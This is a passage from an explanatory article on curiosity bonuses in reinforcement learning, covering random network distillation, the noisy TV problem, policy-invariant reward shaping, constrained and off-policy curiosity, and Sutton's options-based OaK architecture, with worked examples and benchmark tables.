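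*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) extended the test to 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents never received the game score during training, but those using features like those of Pathak and colleagues still scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, a half-broken wall is harder to predict than a full one. Losing brings back the familiar full wall, so the agent tried to stay alive. When two curious agents played Pong against each other, their rallies eventually grew long enough to break the game software.

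Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works so well in games because designers lead players towards success through a series of new things to see. This makes games an easier test of curiosity than a task like delivering parcels, where nobody has arranged the town so that the most interesting streets lead the robot to its customers. Even in games, curious agents sometimes did worse than random play, as in Atlantis and Ice Hockey.

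### The noisy TV

The same paper tested the sum of the two rewards in another nine-room maze, with a primary reward only at the goal. Agents without curiosity never found the goal, while those with curiosity usually learned to reach it every time.

Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. This tested a thought experiment called the *noisy TV problem*, in which an agent rewarded for prediction errors should get stuck watching a source of unpredictable images. Learning slowed drastically, but some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long training. The features that ignore moving leaves help little here, because the agent's own action changes the picture.

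Two months later, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced a bonus that does not require the agent to predict the future. A network with fixed, random weights turns each image into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers for the images the agent has seen, and its error is the intrinsic reward:

i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

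Here x is the image, f is the fixed network and f̂ is the one that learns. The error is high for unfamiliar images and falls as they become familiar. The correct answer for each image never changes, so a random choice between two familiar images soon stops being rewarding.

Burda and colleagues compared random network distillation (RND) with ordinary prediction error and with no bonus, on six games where rewards are hard to find. Their hardest test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and treasure while avoiding traps. Random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018).

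| Game | No bonus | Prediction error | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

The method became famous for its score on Montezuma's Revenge. The best agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and an agent rewarded only with the bonus explored 21. The benefit was uneven across games.

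In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the prediction-error bonus did worse than one with no bonus. By the end of training, it was moving back and forth between two rooms. The test version of the game sometimes repeated the player's last action at random, so an agent near a doorway could not predict which room it would be in next. Like the screen that always gives 2, the doorway produced a bonus that never faded, and the agent gave up points to stay there.

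RND also affected what agents did after they had collected all the primary reward they could reliably get. They often began interacting with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that these moments stayed unusual because they are hard to reach and so were rare in the agents' experience. This behaviour resembles the fading screen more than the persistent one, since it appeared after the agents had taken the reward they knew how to get.

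The bonus was also too weak to encourage long-term planning. To finish the first level, the player has to save two keys for the last two doors, even though using them earlier earns points immediately. The intrinsic reward for saving keys didn't make up for those lost points, and the agents rarely found the right strategy.

### Attempts to switch off the television

RND does not fully solve the noisy TV problem, because a television can show images that are new as well as unpredictable. The 2025 paper *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* added random noise to one room of a four-room maze. An RND agent's success rate fell by about 11%, and the agent spent two to four times as long in the noisy room as one that used a different method.

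In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the agent carried the television through a maze and could watch it at any time. Only one of the curious agents tested, which combined RND with a memory of past surprises, did better than an agent with no bonus.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues tried to subtract the part of the prediction error that learning cannot remove. They trained a network to predict both the next state and the typical squared error of that prediction. The bonus is the actual squared error minus the predicted one. At the robot's lamp, it would be 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 once the network had learned that the colours are random. In mazes of four and six rooms with a television that the agent controlled, their agent explored widely, while one that used ordinary prediction error did not. Without the television, the two did about equally well.

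Another remedy uses memory. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) calls the same failure the "couch-potato" problem. Its agent stores what it has seen and gets a bonus for reaching places many steps away from anything stored. Changing the channel takes only one step, so the new picture counts as nearby and brings no bonus.

A bonus can also fade as its designer hopes. In *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022), an agent with RND explored all of a small maze, and then its bonus faded because nothing in the maze was new any more.

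### Where the benchmarks stand now

In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 scored above the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set, including Montezuma's Revenge. Agent57 builds on a curiosity method called Never Give Up, which multiplies a measure of how new something is in the current episode by a measure of how new it is in the agent's whole lifetime. The lifetime measure comes from RND.

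Researchers still use the early methods for comparison. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), a study involving fruit flies, includes RND, Never Give Up and the method of Pathak and colleagues among seven representative kinds of curiosity. *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards* (2026) reports that recent work on noisy worlds has also returned to Schmidhuber's second idea of 1991, which is to reward learning progress instead of raw error.

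*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tests 24 intrinsic rewards by how useful a world model each one produces. The agent first explores for intrinsic reward alone, then uses its world model to do tasks. In 25 simulated movement tasks, such as walking and balancing, many of the agents matched one trained on the task's own reward. In Craftax, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools, the best agent reached only 51% of the performance of one trained on the game's own reward.

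Exploration helped much more when the agents could then practise the game. After 500,000 steps of practice in Craftax, an agent that had first explored with Never Give Up scored 15.8, while one that started from scratch scored 5.9. The second agent would have needed about 3.1 million steps to reach the same score. The first agent's 500,000 steps don't include the 5 million it spent exploring.

Simpler kinds of curiosity sometimes worked better than more complicated ones. Across nine settings, plain prediction error gave an average gain of 17.7%, compared with 12.8% for the features of Pathak and colleagues. Rewards for control, such as empowerment, did poorly when the agent had to learn from images. Keller and colleagues also kept intrinsic and primary reward separate. One policy explored for intrinsic reward and another learned the task, so the task policy had no reason to keep watching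 a screen.

Belikov doubts that any information-based reward alone can prevent camping on a toy, and suggests changing the environment instead. In his proposal, every action uses energy, and an agent that is low on energy loses control of its movements. An agent that seeks empowerment would then have to leave its toy to find food. He has not yet run the experiment. He also suggests that competition from other agents might stop the camping, but not if the agents divide the toys between them.

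### When the highest bonus misses the most information

A designer who adds a bonus hopes that an agent with a high intrinsic reward will have learned a lot. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) show in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* that even an agent that maximises the bonus perfectly may not have learned a lot.

The main example is a machine whose alarm may ring once, at a time the agent doesn't know in advance, or never. At the start, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. In inspection mode, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark. In play mode, the display stays on and shows random colours and digits, which the agent can influence by pressing buttons. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, so it has nothing to learn from watching. It can hear the alarm in both modes.

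Viteri and colleagues say that one policy explores at least as well as another if, whatever the world is like, its record could be used to imitate what the other policy would have seen. An agent that inspects can imitate what it would have seen by playing, because it knows how the display works, so it can generate suitable colours and digits, and it has heard the same alarm. An agent that plays can't produce the answer that inspection would give, because after any period of silence the alarm might still ring later. Inspection is therefore strictly more informative than play.

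Several common bonuses still favour play:

- Visit counts favour it whenever the total covers at least 64 steps, because the display shows a greater variety of observations. The proof uses a particular kind of pseudo-count.
- Prediction error, measured as surprise, favours it at every discount factor below 1, because the display stays random.
- Empowerment favours it because the buttons control the digits, which is worth 1 bit whenever the display is active.

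Better training would not help here, since a better optimiser would choose play more reliably.

The information-gain bonus favours inspection at every discount factor below 1, but not if the agent adds up its gains without discounting. An agent that plays either hears the alarm eventually or becomes ever more certain that it will never ring. Its total gain approaches 2 bits, the same as for inspection, so the bonus no longer favours inspecting over playing.

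The agent's behaviour also depends on how the bonus measures belief change. In another example, an agent can learn four hidden bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. If the bonus is information gain, the first option gives 4 bits and the second gives 3, so the agent prefers to learn everything. If the bonus is instead the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the 16 possible worlds, learning all four bits at once gives 1.875, while learning three bits one at a time gives 1 for each, or 3 in total. The agent then prefers to learn less in more steps.

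Viteri and colleagues also prove that information gain works if the number of possible worlds is finite, the agent starts by giving each of them a nonzero probability, and it adds up its gains without discounting. Under these conditions, a policy that explores strictly better always has a higher expected total. If some policy can learn everything that any other policy could, only policies of that kind maximise the bonus. An infinite set of possible worlds needs further conditions, which the alarm example does not meet.

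The condition about discounting is demanding because most agents discount. With a discount factor of 0.9, 2 bits ten steps later count for only about 0.7, so an agent that can have either those or 1 bit now will take the 1 bit and learn less.

These results come from small invented worlds and perfect optimisation, so they do not show how often real agents fail this way. Prediction error did well in the tests by Keller and colleagues even though it fails in the alarm example. Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that is always higher for better exploration, but prove that no algorithm can calculate it in every case. Sometimes no policy can learn everything. If a machine lets the agent read one of two hidden bits and then shuts down, the agent cannot learn the other, whatever its bonus.

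## Can curiosity be added without changing what the best policy is?

An agent that never leaves the junction with the screen is following the best policy for the reward its designer gave it, so more training would not help. The designer has to change the bonus or how the agent uses it. Researchers have tried cancelling the bonus later, letting it fade, limiting it when it lowers the agent's primary reward, and using it to train a separate policy.

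### Bonuses that cancel out

Any extra reward can cause this problem, not only a reward for novelty. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to their account, which Klassen (2016) quotes in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It earned more reward with every circle because part of each circle led towards the goal.

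The parcel robot could do the same on a single street. Suppose it starts at A and must pass B and then C to reach the customer. The delivery earns 1 and ends the task, and the discount factor is 0.9. The designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step towards the customer. Going straight there has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 from the bonuses and 0.81 from the delivery, or 3.52. Pacing between A and B for ever has a return of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.26, so the best policy is now never to deliver the parcel.

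Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), whose paper Klassen's slides explain, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose A, B and C have potentials of 1, 2 and 3, and the potential is 0 once the robot has delivered the parcel. A step from A to B then earns 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, and a step back from B to A earns 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1.

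| Route | Bonus at each step | Discounted sum of bonuses | Discounted delivery reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, customer | 0.8, 0.7, −3 | −1 | 0.81 |
| A, B, A, B, C, customer | 0.8, −1.1, 0.8, 0.7, −3 | −1 | 0.66 |
| A, B, A, B, … for ever | 0.8, −1.1, 0.8, −1.1, … | −1 | 0 |

The bonuses always add up to −1, which is minus the potential of the starting point. This follows from writing out the discounted sum, with Φ₀ for the potential of the first state, Φ₁ for the next, and so on:

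(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … = −Φ₀

In this telescoping sum, each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once with the same discount, so only the first is left. The robot's choices cannot change where it started, so the bonus lowers every policy's return by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

If the task ends in a state whose potential is not zero, that last potential doesn't cancel. The robot could then gain reward by finishing its day in a high-potential state with the parcel still on board. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) explains that counting the final potential as zero wherever the robot stops fixes this.

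Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward leaves the best policy unchanged in every possible task. Others can still do so in a particular task, as the screen did at the junction when its weight was 0.4. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) later worked out all the changes to the reward that preserve the best policies of a given task.

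The theorem holds for any potential, including useless ones, so the designer still has to find a good one. Ng and colleagues suggested using the value of each state under the best policy. On the robot's street these values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The combined reward is then 0 for every step of the direct route and −0.171 for a step back from B to A, so the robot can recognise a mistake immediately, but a designer who knows these values has already solved the task. Forbes and colleagues cite a 2003 proof by Eric Wiewiora that a potential has the same effect as giving the agent better value estimates to start from, which helps it learn faster but doesn't give it anything new to pursue.

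### Curiosity as a loan

A curiosity bonus depends on the agent's history, so it doesn't fit this formula, which uses a fixed potential for each state. With visit counts, the bonus for a street shrinks with every trip. With random network distillation (RND), the bonus for an image depends on every image the agent has trained on.

Forbes and colleagues extended the theorem to potentials that depend on history, and used it to convert ordinary curiosity bonuses. In a task that ends after N steps, the agent receives its bonuses F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on as usual. At the last step, it receives no new bonus and has to repay all the earlier ones:

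final charge = F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_N₋₂/γ

The division by γ works like interest on a loan. In a four-step task with a bonus of 1 on each of the first three steps and a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty on the last step is 1.37 + 1.23 + 1.11 ≈ 3.72. Discounted to the start of the task, the penalty is 0.729 × 3.72 ≈ 2.71, which exactly equals the discounted total of the three bonuses.

Each curiosity bonus leads to an equal deduction from the agent's reward later, and nothing the agent does after receiving the bonus can change that deduction. The agent therefore can't gain by choosing an action for its bonus, so the best policy is the same as without curiosity. The proof requires that the task ends and that no bonus depends on actions the agent takes after receiving it. Visit counts and RND meet the second condition, but empowerment does not.

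The bonuses can only influence an agent that doesn't yet fully understand this arrangement, because one that did would ignore them. Forbes and colleagues deliberately subtract the bonuses at the end, so that the agent takes a long time to learn that novelty brings no lasting gain and explores in the meantime. Their more general method subtracts each bonus a fixed number of steps after the agent receives it, such as one or ten.

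They tested the methods in a small grid world where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent got a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a bonus of β divided by the number of times it had visited the current square. With β at 0.025 and a discount factor of 0.995, the agent could increase its total discounted reward by standing still. A second step on the same square added a bonus of 0.0125, while delaying an immediate arrival at the goal by one step reduced the discounted goal reward by only 0.005.

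| Bonus | Training steps needed, in millions | Steps to reach the goal after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | did not learn the task | 635 |
| Plain | 6.07 | 62 |
| Repaid at the end | 1.26 | 51 |
| Repaid after ten steps | 1.19 | 38 |
| Repaid after one step | 1.67 | 38 |

The versions in the last three rows also subtract the average bonus at each step. Without this adjustment, most steps give a reward and the last one gives a large penalty, so the agent at first learns to avoid the end of the task, where the goal is. Without it, the agent that gave back its bonuses at the end failed to learn the task at all.

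Longer tasks cause a more serious problem. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that receives a bonus of 1 at the start of a 1,000-step task must receive a penalty of about 23,000 at the end to cancel it. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tried the method with RND on Montezuma's Revenge, and the agent never scored a point. Cancelling each bonus after one step worked better, but still led to significantly lower scores than plain RND, which doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

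### Bonuses that fade

A simpler remedy is to reduce β to zero before training ends. From then on, the agent maximises only the primary reward, so the best policy is the original one. Forbes and colleagues tested this in the 2025 experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, using a method called policy-invariant explicit shaping and scheduling the bonus to reach zero halfway through training. The agent did well early on, but its score fell quickly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. It seems to have needed curiosity to keep earning points as well as to find them.

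A fixed schedule doesn't depend on what the agent has learned. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead base the bonus on information gain, which shrinks as the agent becomes less uncertain. In their main practical version, the agent trains several world models on the same experience and gets a bonus where their predictions differ. At the lamp with random colours, the agent can never predict the next colour, but the models' estimates of the odds converge, so the bonus disappears.

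Caron and colleagues prove that information gain approaches zero as the agent gathers more data, and that the value of each state then approaches its value without the bonus. The proof mainly requires that the agent's starting beliefs don't rule out the truth and that the data can distinguish the truth from the alternatives.

The result holds only in the limit, and the approach can be slow. For one kind of world model, they show that the bonus shrinks in proportion to

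n^(−1/(2 + d/k))

where n is the amount of data, d is the number of variables that describe the state and action, and k measures how smoothly the world responds to changes in them. With k at 1 and two variables, halving the bonus takes 16 times as much data. With ten variables, it takes about 4,000 times as much. This rate assumes that the agent collects data without choosing what to sample, and an agent that looks for informative experience may do better.

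A test of the idea used Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The test added random noise that was stronger at high speed and near the bottom of the valley. As the world models learned, the information-gain bonus approached zero, but prediction error and entropy (a measure of how unpredictable the next state is) did not. An agent that used its models to plan for information gain solved the task within 1,000 steps in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 8 of 20 for one that planned for entropy.

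Planning was essential to this success. In a version with constant noise, an agent that received the same information-gain bonus only after each action never solved the task in the time allowed. In separate maze tests, planning without the bonus didn't help much either. A bonus that behaves correctly in the limit can therefore still do little for an agent that can't look ahead to where it will find information.

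*Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, from February 2026, uses a small network to choose the weight β for each state. Training adjusts this network so that larger weighted bonuses correlate with higher primary returns afterwards. Curiosity should then count for more where it tends to lead to reward, and for less elsewhere.

The method did as well as or better than fixed weights in four of five grid-world tasks, without separate tuning for each one. In two tasks where the researchers tracked the weights, most weights had fallen close to the minimum by the end of training. The fifth task was a large empty room with a reward only at the goal. The agent almost never received a reward, so the network had no correlation to learn from and the weights hardly changed. Adaptive weighting is therefore least useful before the agent has found any reward, when it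 most needs to explore.

The method also doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. The network's weights have a lower limit of 0.1, so curiosity disappears only if the bonus itself does. Suppose the task at the junction gives a reward of only 0.1 per step, so that it is worth 1 in total, while the screen still gives a bonus of 2 each time. Watching once before starting the task is worth 2β + 0.9, which is more than 1 whenever β is above 0.05, so an agent whose overall weight could not fall below 0.1 would never leave the screen.

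### Curiosity under a constraint

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, allow curiosity only where it costs no primary reward. For a policy π, let Jₑ(π) be its expected primary return and Jᵢ(π) its expected intrinsic return. Ideally, the agent would

maximise Jₑ(π) + Jᵢ(π), subject to Jₑ(π) = max Jₑ

The maximum on the right is over all policies. Curiosity therefore only chooses among policies that are equally good at the task. If two streets lead to a customer equally fast, the robot takes the less familiar one, but it never delivers later for the sake of novelty.

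Nobody knows the highest possible primary return in advance, so Chen and colleagues estimate it as they go. Their method, extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimisation (EIPO), trains two policies. One maximises the primary reward alone. The other maximises

(1 + α)eₜ + iₜ

where α is at least zero. If the second policy earns less primary reward than the first, the algorithm raises α, which makes curiosity count for less. If it earns more, the algorithm lowers α. At the junction, with a bonus of 2 for each viewing, the agent would leave the screen once α rose above 1.

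Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games, using RND as the bonus and running each method at least five times per game. They compared methods by the chance that a run of one would outscore a run of the other, averaged across the games. Plain RND had a 49% chance of beating an agent that trained on the game score alone, so adding curiosity made no overall difference. It helped a lot in Montezuma's Revenge but lowered scores in games such as James Bond, where rewards are easy to find. EIPO had a 65% chance of beating the agent without curiosity and a 59% chance of beating a version of RND whose bonus shrank on a fixed schedule.

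In most games α rose during training, so the agent gradually shifted from exploring to earning points. In Carnival, α fell near the end, and the agent's score jumped at the same time. A schedule that only reduces the bonus could not have made this change. In a smaller set of games, Chen and colleagues tried several fixed weights for RND. No single weight worked well in all of them, and EIPO outperformed RND even when they tuned RND's weight for each game.

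The guarantee holds only for the ideal problem, which the EIPO algorithm approximates. EIPO compares the curious policy with the best reward-only policy it has found so far, which may be far from the best possible. It also assumes that the two policies behave similarly, so that experience from one can train the other. The improvements were less consistent when EIPO used the prediction-error bonus of Pathak and colleagues instead of RND.

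A 2025 method by Forbes and colleagues applies a similar limit to individual actions, estimating each action's primary and intrinsic returns separately. When an action is worse for the primary reward but the bonus would make it look at least as good overall, the algorithm cuts the bonus just enough to prevent this. At the junction, watching the screen before starting the task has a primary return of 9, compared with 10 for starting immediately. If β is 0.6, each viewing earns a bonus of 1.2. For an agent that already goes straight to the task, the algorithm would cut that bonus to just under 1, so starting immediately would still have the higher total return.

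This method lets the total bonus depend on what the agent does, unlike the methods that cancel every bonus. The agent can also keep receiving bonuses until training ends. On Montezuma's Revenge, all three versions of the method did significantly better than earlier methods that preserve the best policy. One version left the bonus untouched at first and phased in the correction as the estimates improved. It scored highest of the three and significantly outscored plain RND.

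The correction depends on the agent's estimate of the primary return. An agent that has never found any primary reward may estimate that every action has a primary return of zero. The algorithm then leaves every bonus in place, which helps early in training, when the agent still needs to explore. But if the agent wrongly estimates that a good route is worthless, the algorithm may cut the bonus for that route. The proof therefore assumes that the estimates become accurate. It also assumes that training never settles on a policy that changing one action would clearly improve.

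### One policy to explore and another to exploit

Designers can also keep the bonus out of the policy they plan to use. DeepMind's Never Give Up, published in 2020, trains a family of policies with different values of β. The policy with β set to zero maximises only the game score. The others explore to different degrees, and all the policies learn from shared experience. This is *off-policy learning*, in which an agent learns about one way of behaving from experience gathered while behaving another way.

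The parcel robot could follow a curious policy on Monday and find a short cut. Its delivery policy could then learn from Monday's records that the short cut saves time, without receiving a reward for novelty. The best delivery policy would therefore be the same as without curiosity.

Never Give Up averaged 8,400 points on Pitfall!, more than the average human, whereas RND had failed to score. Agent57, released later in 2020, added a controller that learns which policy in the family should act. The policies also differ in their discount factors, as *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* explains, so the controller can change how far ahead the agent looks as well as how much it explores. DeepMind's 2022 successor, MEME, also passed the human benchmark on all 57 games, with about 200 times less experience than Agent57.

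Even with separate policies, curiosity has drawbacks during training. A robot that spends Monday exploring delivers fewer parcels that day, and it can damage itself on a bad road whichever policy is controlling it. The delivery policy also depends on the data collected under the curious policies. If those policies keep the robot in front of a television all week, the delivery policy learns very little about the streets.

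The two policies also have to differ enough. Chen and colleagues tested an earlier approach that trains a curious policy and a reward-only policy but keeps the curious one close to the reward-only one. They compared methods on the games where plain RND beats training on the score alone, and measured each score relative to that of an agent without curiosity. The average was 1.5 for the method that kept the policies close, 385 for plain RND and 436 for EIPO. A few games with enormous differences dominate these averages, so the gap between 385 and 436 means little. But the 1.5 suggests that keeping the policies close lost nearly all the benefit of exploring.

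### From the best policy to the learned one

All these guarantees concern the best policy, but an agent with limited training may never learn it. Forbes and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where the best route to the goal takes 13 steps along the edge of a cliff. An agent without a bonus found this route in about 500 attempts, while one with plain RND needed about 4,000 to earn a similar reward. One of the methods that subtract each bonus ten steps later is proven to leave the best policy unchanged, yet its agents took longer routes on average after 5,000 attempts. The method that subtracts all the bonuses at the end has the same guarantee, but its agent scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge.

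A designer with limited time may therefore do better with a bonus that changes the best policy slightly but leads the agent to reward. A bonus that is guaranteed not to change the best policy also won't correct mistakes in the primary reward. If the robot's best policy is to stand at a faulty scanner collecting points for parcels that don't exist, that will still be the best policy after the designer adds such a bonus.

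The guarantees also don't determine what the agent comes to value. Suppose two robots learn the same fast delivery round, but only one trained with a curiosity bonus that was later deducted from its reward. For much of its training, unfamiliar streets looked valuable to that robot. It may have lost this attraction completely, or it may have learned only that the streets of this particular town aren't worth a detour. Both possibilities are consistent with the theorem and the robot's final behaviour, and the difference might appear only when it starts work in a new town.

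## How can an agent learn many subgoals beside one reward-maximising policy?

An exploration bonus changes the reward, so its designer has to make sure it doesn't also change what the agent ends up doing. A designer can avoid this problem by leaving the reward alone and giving the agent extra things to learn. The parcel robot's main policy would still aim only at deliveries, but the robot would also learn how to reach a charger, how to open a gate and how long the traffic on the bridge will last. Each of these is a subtask with its own measure of success, and success at it adds nothing to the primary reward.

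### One formula for skills and predictions

An option is a policy together with a rule for when to stop following it. In the option "go to the charger", the policy steers the robot from any street, and the option ends when the robot arrives. A single action, such as turning left, counts as an option that ends after one step. The robot can therefore plan with options and actions in the same way, and can predict the result of going to the charger without imagining every turn.

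The measure of success for a subtask is a *general value function*. An ordinary value function estimates how much reward will follow from a state, and a general one does the same for any signal, such as noise, bumps or battery current. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define it in a form equivalent to

v(s) = E[c₁ + γc₂ + … + γᴷ⁻¹c_K + γᴷ⁻¹z(S_K)]

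E is the average over all possible outcomes when the agent starts in state s and follows a given option. The signal c, called the *cumulant*, takes the place of the reward. K is the step at which the option stops, and z is a final amount that depends on S_K, the state where it stops.

Without discounting, if c is 1 at every step and the option leads to the charger, the value is the expected number of steps to the charger. Now suppose the option leads to a gate, c is always 0, and z is 1 if the gate is open and 0 if it is closed. The value is then the probability of finding the gate open. Both values are predictions because the option is fixed. If the robot instead searches for the option with the highest value, the same formula defines a goal. For example, if c is −1 per step and the robot can stop only at the charger, the best option is the shortest route there.

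The primary task also fits the formula, with the reward as the cumulant and no early stopping. Curiosity can be a subtask with prediction error as its cumulant. The robot could then learn a thoroughly curious policy while its main policy received no reward for novelty.

### Horde and UNREAL

*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) ran many general value functions at once on a real robot, each with its own learner, called a demon. A prediction demon learns what will happen under a fixed policy, and a control demon learns a policy for achieving a goal. Demons can also use each other's answers. For example, one can learn the concept "near an obstacle" as the probability of a bump within a few seconds of random movement, and another can use that to predict whether the robot will be near an obstacle when it reaches the end of a wall.

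Their robot, the Critterbot, had sensors for light, heat, sound, magnetic fields and the temperature of its own motors. Readings from these sensors are hard to model by hand. For instance, computer servers in the next room affected the magnetic readings, and people walking past cast shadows on the light sensors. The robot could drive into walls for hours without damage, so it could gather experience without much supervision.

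A robot can follow only one policy at a time, however many demons it has, so Horde depends on off-policy learning. If the robot follows a wall for three steps and then turns away, a demon learning to follow walls can still use those three steps. Without off-policy learning, it could learn only when the robot happened to follow the wall to the end. Horde learned both goal-directed behaviour and long-range predictions from fragments like those three steps, with constant computation per time step.

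The Critterbot had no main task, so the experiments didn't test whether its extra knowledge would help it earn reward. UNREAL, a DeepMind agent from 2017, played games for the score as its main task, and it also learned extra policies for changing the pixels on its screen as much as possible. It never acted on these policies, but they shared a network with the main policy, so learning them also shaped the features that the main policy used. But a policy for changing pixels ignores the score, so it may be of little use in planning for a high score.

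### The OaK cycle

Sutton's OaK architecture, short for "options and knowledge", is a design for an agent that invents its own subtasks and uses the results to plan. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, summarises the talk in which Sutton set it out. An earlier version is the eleventh of twelve steps in a research programme by Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022), in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*. While the main policy pursues reward, the agent also repeats a cycle:

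1. **Build features.** The agent combines existing features into new ones. The parcel robot might combine "steep street ahead" and "low battery" into a feature that is on only when both are true.
2. **Pose subtasks.** It ranks its features and, for each of the most promising, sets itself the problem of reaching a state where that feature is high.
3. **Learn options.** It learns a policy and a stopping rule that solve each subtask.
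4. **Learn models.** It learns to predict how much reward each option will collect and where the option will end.
5. **Plan.** It uses those predictions to improve its main policy and value function.
6. **Keep what proves useful.** It tracks how much each feature, subtask, option and model contributes, and replaces the least useful ones.

If planning never uses a model, the agent eventually deletes the model, its option and its subtask, and tries a new feature instead. All six steps run continuously, with no separate training period. The Alberta Plan also includes an "option keyboard", which lets the agent combine several subtasks like notes in a chord. In one version, combining "at the charger" and "gate open" gives the robot the task of ending in a state where the sum of those two features is high.

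OaK is constructivist in Piaget's sense, because the designer supplies a way of making concepts and the agent makes them from its own experience. Sutton describes the aim as a mind that "contains nothing specific to the world" (The Tech, *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, 2026). He showed a video of a baby moving from toy to toy and described the baby's play as a series of problems it had set itself, such as making a toy repeat a sound. He said nobody could build in all such problems beforehand.

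The design also resembles Drescher's program, which Sutton and colleagues cite as a forerunner of Horde. An option's model is like one of Drescher's schemas, but for a whole skill instead of a single action. The two designs differ in which concepts they keep. Ramstad's version of the program formed concepts without any notion of value. An OaK agent could also form the idea of a hidden object, but would keep it in the long run only if it helped with learning or planning.

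### Subtasks that count the cost

An agent can solve a subtask perfectly and still learn something of little use. Suppose a robot learns an option that takes the shortest route to its charger, and the route crosses a muddy field where the robot loses a point at every step. A planner that maximises points will rarely choose that option.

Sutton, Machado and colleagues therefore propose *reward-respecting subtasks*. The cumulant is the primary reward itself, so the option has to collect reward, and avoid penalties, on the way to its goal. The subtask differs from the main task only in its final amount. For a subtask about feature i, that amount is

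zᵢ(s) = v̂(s) + (w̄ᵢ − wᵢ)xᵢ(s)

Here v̂(s) is the agent's current estimate of the state's value for the main task, calculated as a weighted sum of the state's features. The level of feature i in state s is xᵢ(s), and its current weight is wᵢ. The *bonus weight* w̄ᵢ is one of the highest values that wᵢ reaches as it varies over time. The term (w̄ᵢ − wᵢ)xᵢ(s) is the *stopping bonus*, which the subtask adds for ending where the feature is high.

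Suppose the robot's weights are 0.8 for each parcel on board and 0.1 for being at the charger. When it is at the charger with two parcels on board, the estimated value is 1.6 + 0.1 = 1.7. On cold days, when the battery drains quickly, the charger's weight rises to 1.5, which the robot uses as the bonus weight. The stopping bonus is 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4, so stopping there is worth 1.7 + 1.4 = 3.1.

The robot could instead deliver both parcels on the way. It would collect 2 points and reach the charger with nothing on board. Stopping there empty is worth 1.5, so the total is 3.5. If we ignore discounting, the best option for this subtask is to make the deliveries first, even though the subtask is about reaching the charger.

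Without the stopping bonus, the subtask would be almost the same as the main task, and solving it would probably teach the robot nothing new. The bonus is also why a subtask is worth having only when a feature's importance varies. If the charger were always worth 0.1, the robot could learn that once and never need to plan about it again. Because the charger's worth changes, the robot can use mild days to prepare a skill it will need on cold ones.

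The option stops when stopping is worth at least as much as continuing. It doesn't have to reach its feature, so if a robot heading for the charger is next to a customer, it may do better by delivering a parcel and stopping there.

### Two rooms and a field of penalties

Sutton and Machado's group first tested the idea in a grid of 72 squares, with two rooms joined by a single hallway square. The agent starts in one room and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the other. A grey area between the start and the hallway gives a reward of −1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best route goes around the grey area and has a return of 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.843.

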